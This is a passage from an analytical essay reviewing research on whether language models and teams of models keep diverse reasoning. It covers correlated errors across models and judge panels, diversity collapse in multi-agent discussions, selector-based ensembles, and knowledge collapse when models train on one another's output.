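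Much of the evidence also depends on Gemini's judgement. The researchers tested it on 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names hidden. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated strongly with the true numbers (0.86), and in debates between two speakers it assigned 82% of the words to the right person. But every debate had at least two speakers, so the test couldn't show how often Gemini would find several voices in text written by one person arguing with themselves.

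The definitions make that mistake more likely. "Wait, that can't be right" counts as a conflict of perspectives, although anyone working alone might write it after finding an error. Gemini agreed fairly well with a human rater about when such behaviours occurred, but both used the same definitions. Their agreement shows that the behaviours occur, but not whether different perspectives produced them.

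The accuracy results don't depend on Gemini, because a program can check a Countdown answer. The safest conclusion is that rewarding accuracy can produce reasoning that includes self-questioning and several strategies within one attempt, and that this helps. The claims about a society of distinct personalities need more support.

### When long reasoning has a price

Trying alternatives uses tokens, which take computing time, so developers have a reason to penalise long answers. Such a penalty applies to a fallback only when the model uses it, so one that is rarely needed adds little to the average penalty, although checking whether it is needed adds some every time.

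Suppose that a fraction s of problems are of type B, that checking the first answer carries a penalty of v, and that trying the second strategy carries a penalty of c. Since the second strategy works on 90% of type B problems, checking and switching when necessary raises the score by

s(0.9 − c) − v

With c = 0.1 and v = 0.02, the gain is 0.38 if half the problems are of type B. If only 2% are, the gain is −0.004, and training would favour giving the first answer without checking it. The model would never use the second strategy, even though that strategy would still solve 90% of the problems that the first one can't. A length penalty is therefore most likely to remove habits that matter on problems that are rare in training.

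Reasoning can become less varied even without such a penalty. In Kim and colleagues' Countdown experiment, shifts of perspective increased until about step 160 and then declined, as the model learned to reach answers with fewer of them. This decline looks like ordinary improvement, since training still mainly rewarded accuracy.

But a shorter text doesn't necessarily come from a simpler network. *Latent Agents* (2026) describes a way to train a debate among several agents into a single model, which cuts the number of tokens by up to 93%. The researchers found a separate direction in the model's activation space for each agent, meaning a distinct pattern of activity. Such a direction is a better candidate for a sub-system than a voice in a transcript, because an experimenter can strengthen or weaken it and see what changes. The agents were there because the researchers had trained the model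 on their debate, so the result doesn't show that RLVR would create them. But it suggests that a model can still represent the different sides of a disagreement after it stops writing them out.

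## Do teams of models keep their differences?

The models in a team are separate from the start, unlike the debaters that *Latent Agents* trained into a single model. But they may still be too alike to help one another, either because they began alike or because they became alike by talking.

If the models in a team answer independently, they can't copy one another's mistakes, so any errors they share must come from their training, their instructions or the question itself. If they read one another's answers, they may also copy mistakes, drop good ideas or settle on whatever the first model suggested. Keeping them separate prevents the copying but doesn't remove the errors they already share.

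### Separate models make the same mistakes

Suppose many websites give the same wrong date for a battle. If two companies train models on those websites, both models will probably repeat the error, even if they never interact. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that anyone monitoring such models may mistake the shared failure for successful checking, because every model gives the same confident answer.

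*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates these shared errors from the randomness in each answer. Fifteen small models made rough numerical estimates. After allowing for a model's average error on each question, its repeated answers were almost uncorrelated, so the sampling was independent. But the errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59 across questions, because the models tended to be wrong about the same quantities in the same direction. By the variance formula for averages, 30 such answers are worth about 1.65 independent ones, and adding more could not raise that above 1.7.

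Panels of models that grade other models have a similar problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on the same 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed.

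This is roughly what the convergence objection would predict if better models were all approaching the same strategy. However, the questions that accurate models still miss may be the ones with faulty answer keys, so some of their shared errors may be correct answers marked wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 of its models missed, and traced some of their agreement to flaws in the test.

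Shared mistakes can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of them, but the others often outvoted it.

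The correlation between pairs of models' errors doesn't determine how well a team can do. Suppose three models answer four yes-or-no questions, and each gets two wrong. In the first case, they all miss the first question, and each misses a different one of the other three. In the second case, they all get the first question right, and a different pair misses each of the others. Any two models share exactly one mistake in both cases, so their errors are uncorrelated. But a majority vote scores 75% in the first case and 25% in the second, while someone who could pick out the right answer whenever at least one model gave it would score 75% in the first and 100% in the second.

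Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often every model fails on the same problem. All 67 models failed on 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%, about two and a half times as often as a standard statistical model predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. No vote among these models, or router choosing between them, could have solved those problems. On a set of 79 science questions, at least one model got each question right when given a list of possible answers, but every model failed on ten of them without the list. Lucky guesses probably hid some of the shared failures when the list was provided.

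Using models from different families helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judge whether claims are true. If the two models accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of r, the probability that both accept a false claim is

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

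If two models each accept 20% of false claims, reducing the correlation between their errors (r) from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the probability that both accept the same false claim from 9.8% to 8.2%. Leaving r at 0.36 but reducing each model's error rate to 15% lowers it more, to 6.8%.

Gorbett and colleagues measured those correlations, which are averages for pairs of models from the same family and from different families. Both models accepted 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in mixed pairs. With a second method, mixed pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9% compared with 8.4% for same-family pairs. These figures come from probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, so they may not hold for written answers.

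Choosing models for their differences can still help. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared ensembles chosen this way with other, equally capable ensembles. The diverse ensembles gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks and more correct answers on nine, though the differences were mostly small. On the tenth, a very hard test called Humanity's Last Exam, they gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions but also 1.2 fewer correct ones, and left 5.5 more unanswered. That could be a good trade for someone supervising the models, who would know to check the unanswered questions.

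### When agents read one another

Copies of one model differ only in their instructions and in what they have seen so far. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 such agents that began building a game at the same moment. Eighteen of them each started a separate line of work in the shared code and named it "mvp-game-loop". In another test, each agent had to create something impressive. More than half built one of two kinds of program, although they could have talked to each other and chosen different projects.

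But copies of a model can also learn to do different jobs. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and told them to search 15 software projects for security flaws. Although the agents had identical weights, they built their own tools and began to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. They found 266 flaws, while agents working independently found 21, and 12 flaws were found by both groups. The independent agents used about a quarter as much computation, but they had to search a smaller area, and within that area the two methods were about equally efficient.

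Groups can also fail to use information in discussion when only one member has it. In a further experiment, the facts shared by all four members of a group favoured the wrong option, while facts known to only one member each showed which option was right. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with only 17% to 36% for groups of other Claude models.

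*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) examines how a group's organisation affects the variety of its ideas. In most of the experiments, three copies of DeepSeek-V3 discussed a research topic for several rounds and then wrote a proposal. The researchers varied the seniority and roles assigned to the agents, and ran 50 separate discussions on each of 20 topics for each type of group.

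Their main measure, the Vendi score, estimates how many distinct ideas a set of proposals contains. A program first turns each proposal into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculates how similar every pair is. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the eigenvalues of the resulting table of similarities, divided by the number of proposals, the score is

exp(−(λ₁ log λ₁ + λ₂ log λ₂ + …))

The score is 2 for two unrelated proposals and 1 for two identical ones. For two proposals with a similarity of 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, and the score is about 1.38. When five AI researchers compared sets of proposals, their majority judgement matched the score 87% of the time.

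The table gives the scores for all topics together and the average within a single topic. DeepSeek-V3 also rated the proposals' quality out of ten.

| Type of group | Variety, all topics | Variety, one topic | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year PhD students | 8.08 | 2.76 | 7.88 |
| A leader and two collaborators | 6.93 | 2.29 | 8.03 |
| A mix of senior and junior researchers | 6.08 | 2.53 | 8.32 |
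| Researchers without distinct roles | 5.57 | 1.66 or 3.09 | 7.95 |
| Experts from different fields | 4.65 | 2.20 | 8.50 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure of the interaction, rather than any weakness in the models, causes most of the loss of diversity. Collaborators with a leader stayed close to the leader's opening remarks, often began by agreeing with someone, and openly disagreed in fewer than 1% of sessions. Senior researchers who talked as equals produced slightly more varied proposals than junior ones, so seniority alone didn't reduce variety. A leader also reduced variety at all three settings of temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output. In that experiment, the structure of the group explained 42% of the variation in scores, compared with 14% for temperature.

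But the evidence about leaders is weaker than it looks, because the paper's results for groups without distinct roles conflict. Their variety score within a topic is 3.09 in the temperature experiment, but about 1.66 when calculated from a comparison with mixed models. If the lower figure is right, adding a leader increased variety within each topic, as it did when the researchers scored all topics together.

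The paper also recommends that agents write down their ideas before reading anyone else's. Yet in a controlled test with senior researchers, this scored 2.67, while letting everyone read the whole discussion scored 3.13. For students it made almost no difference. With GPT-5.1, writing alone first did better than an ordinary discussion (2.53 compared with 1.66), but full visibility again did best, at 2.82. These experiments show that identical models can produce quite different amounts of variety depending on how they work together, but not that reading one another's ideas reduces it.

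Going from three agents to seven raised the average variety score within a topic only slightly, from 3.09 to 3.32. Variety per agent, which the paper emphasises, fell from 1.03 to 0.47, mostly because the score was divided by seven instead of three.

Using different base models seems more promising. Chen and colleagues built teams from DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. On five topics, mixing the models raised the score of the experts from different fields by 34% but did not significantly change the students' score. But in a larger test on all 20 topics, teams of students scored 3.40 with mixed models and 2.76 with DeepSeek-V3 alone. The five-topic test used half as many discussions per topic, which may have lowered the mixed teams' scores.

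These scores measure the range of ideas, which could be wide even if the range of values is narrow. Three agents might propose very different experiments and still make the same trade-off between safety and speed. To test for a range of values, researchers would need to give the agents decisions in which aims such as safety and speed conflict.

### Mixed teams or copies of the best model?

Two well-known results about teams of models seem to contradict each other. In 2024, Junlin Wang and colleagues reported that a Mixture-of-Agents, in which different models propose answers and another model blends them, did better than any single model. In 2025, Li and colleagues reported that Self-MoA, which blends several answers from the best model, consistently did better than blending answers from different models.

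Differences in quality between models explain part of the conflict. In the study that included 67 models, Chen formed every team of three from a smaller pool of 15. On average, a majority vote scored 10 percentage points below the team's best member on a hard test and 2 points below on an easier set, because weaker models could outvote a stronger one. But when the models were about equally good, teams of three different models beat three answers from the best model by an average of 2.7 points. The correlation between errors was 0.42 for different models and 0.80 for repeated answers from the same model. On a maths test, the mixed teams' advantage was smaller and not statistically significant.

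Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, propose that the result also depends on how well the system picks among the answers. Let M be the average quality of a mixed team's answers and O the average quality of its best answer to each question. Let s be the selector's skill, which is 0 if it does no better than a random choice and 1 if it always finds the best answer. The quality of the chosen answer is then sO + (1 − s)M. If copies of the best single model have an average quality of μ, the mixed team does better when s is above

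s* = (μ − M)/(O − M)

Suppose three models have average scores of 80, 70 and 60, and the best of their three answers averages 90. Then M = 70, O = 90 and μ = 80, so s* = 10/20 = 0.5. A selector with skill 0.75 gets 85 from the mixed team, which beats the copies' 80, but one with skill 0.25 gets only 75. If the weaker models improved enough to raise M to 75 without changing O, the threshold would fall to 0.33. This fits Chen's finding that mixing works better among models of similar quality.

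The formula assumes that copies of one model give such similar answers that choosing among them gains nothing. This can be badly wrong for reasoning problems, where a model may fail many times before it succeeds. If the best of the three copies' answers averaged 84 instead of 80, the mixed team would need a skill above 0.625. The expression for quality is true by definition, because the paper defines s as the fraction of the gap between M and O that the selector gains, so it can't be used to predict quality until someone has measured s.

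To test the idea, Maryanskyy and colleagues gave five kinds of team 42 tasks each, from coding to ethics, for 210 trials in total. They compared each result with a single answer from Claude Opus, so a win rate of 0.5 means the team did no better than one model. Three AI judges selected the answers in some teams and also scored all the results, so they may have favoured their own choices. The last column shows win rates from two other judges, who had no part in the selection.

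| Team | Method | Original judges | Independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Haiku | Judges select | 0.929 | 0.726 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judges select | 0.810 | 0.611 |
| Three copies of Opus | Judges select | 0.512 | 0.500 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Members vote | 0.496 | 0.506 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | A model blends the answers | 0.179 | 0.312 |

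The same mixed team did well when judges selected an answer, no better than one model when its members voted, and badly when another model blended the answers. The independent judges ranked the three methods in the same order but found a much smaller advantage for the mixed team over the single model. The team with Haiku, a weaker model, did best. The researchers suggest that a weak answer makes the best one easier to recognise, but they hadn't planned this comparison. Haiku replaced GPT-5.4, so the result doesn't show what adding a weak model would do.

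The experiment always used Opus as its baseline, so selection could have won without any benefit from diversity if the judges simply preferred Gemini's answers. Comparing selection with each model alone would help settle whether diversity mattered.

The proposed threshold also fits the Self-MoA result better than the original Mixture-of-Agents result. Mixture-of-Agents succeeded by blending answers, which was the worst method in this experiment. Maryanskyy and colleagues suggest that Mixture-of-Agents' repeated rounds of refinement worked like a better selector. They call their reconciliation of the two results a hypothesis because they didn't reproduce either experiment.

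### Models that train on each other's output

All these experiments with teams used prompting and left the models' weights unchanged, so a team that converged in one discussion could start the next with its original variety. Training models on each other's output could make the loss of variety permanent. If a model stops producing some piece of information, later models that learn only from its text cannot recover it.

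Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, did change the weights. They divided a fixed collection of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 identical copies of a small language model. Each copy trained on its share, then wrote continuations of passages from it. They pooled and shuffled this new text, divided it equally among the models, and trained them on it in the next round. They repeated the cycle for ten rounds and measured how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text.

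A single model did best over the first two or three rounds because it could train on all the real text, but it deteriorated quickly once it had to learn from its own output. The 16 models started out worst but improved over time. Averaged over the ten rounds, four models did best in both model families tested. The best number of models was still rising in a test with 20 rounds.

The convergence objection therefore holds for the first round but not for the tenth. A developer who compared these options after one round would choose the single model and see the harm only later. With 350 million parameters instead of 125 million, the single model collapsed more severely, and 16 models did best over ten rounds. Replacing a tenth of the generated text with real text in each round reduced the deterioration but hardly changed the best number of models.

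Hodel and West suggest two reasons why having more models helps. Text from another model is more likely to contain something new, and dividing the text among models means that each trains on less of it, which helps once the text is poor. The second benefit doesn't come from differences between the models. In further tests, neither the amount of data nor the number of models fully explained the results. The largest models tested had fewer than 0.4 billion parameters, so it is uncertain whether the best number of models would be similar for leading models.

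The experiment also doesn't show how different the models remained. It measures diversity by the number of models, which stays at four even if all four become alike. They may well have become alike, since every model learned from the same shuffled pool after the first round.
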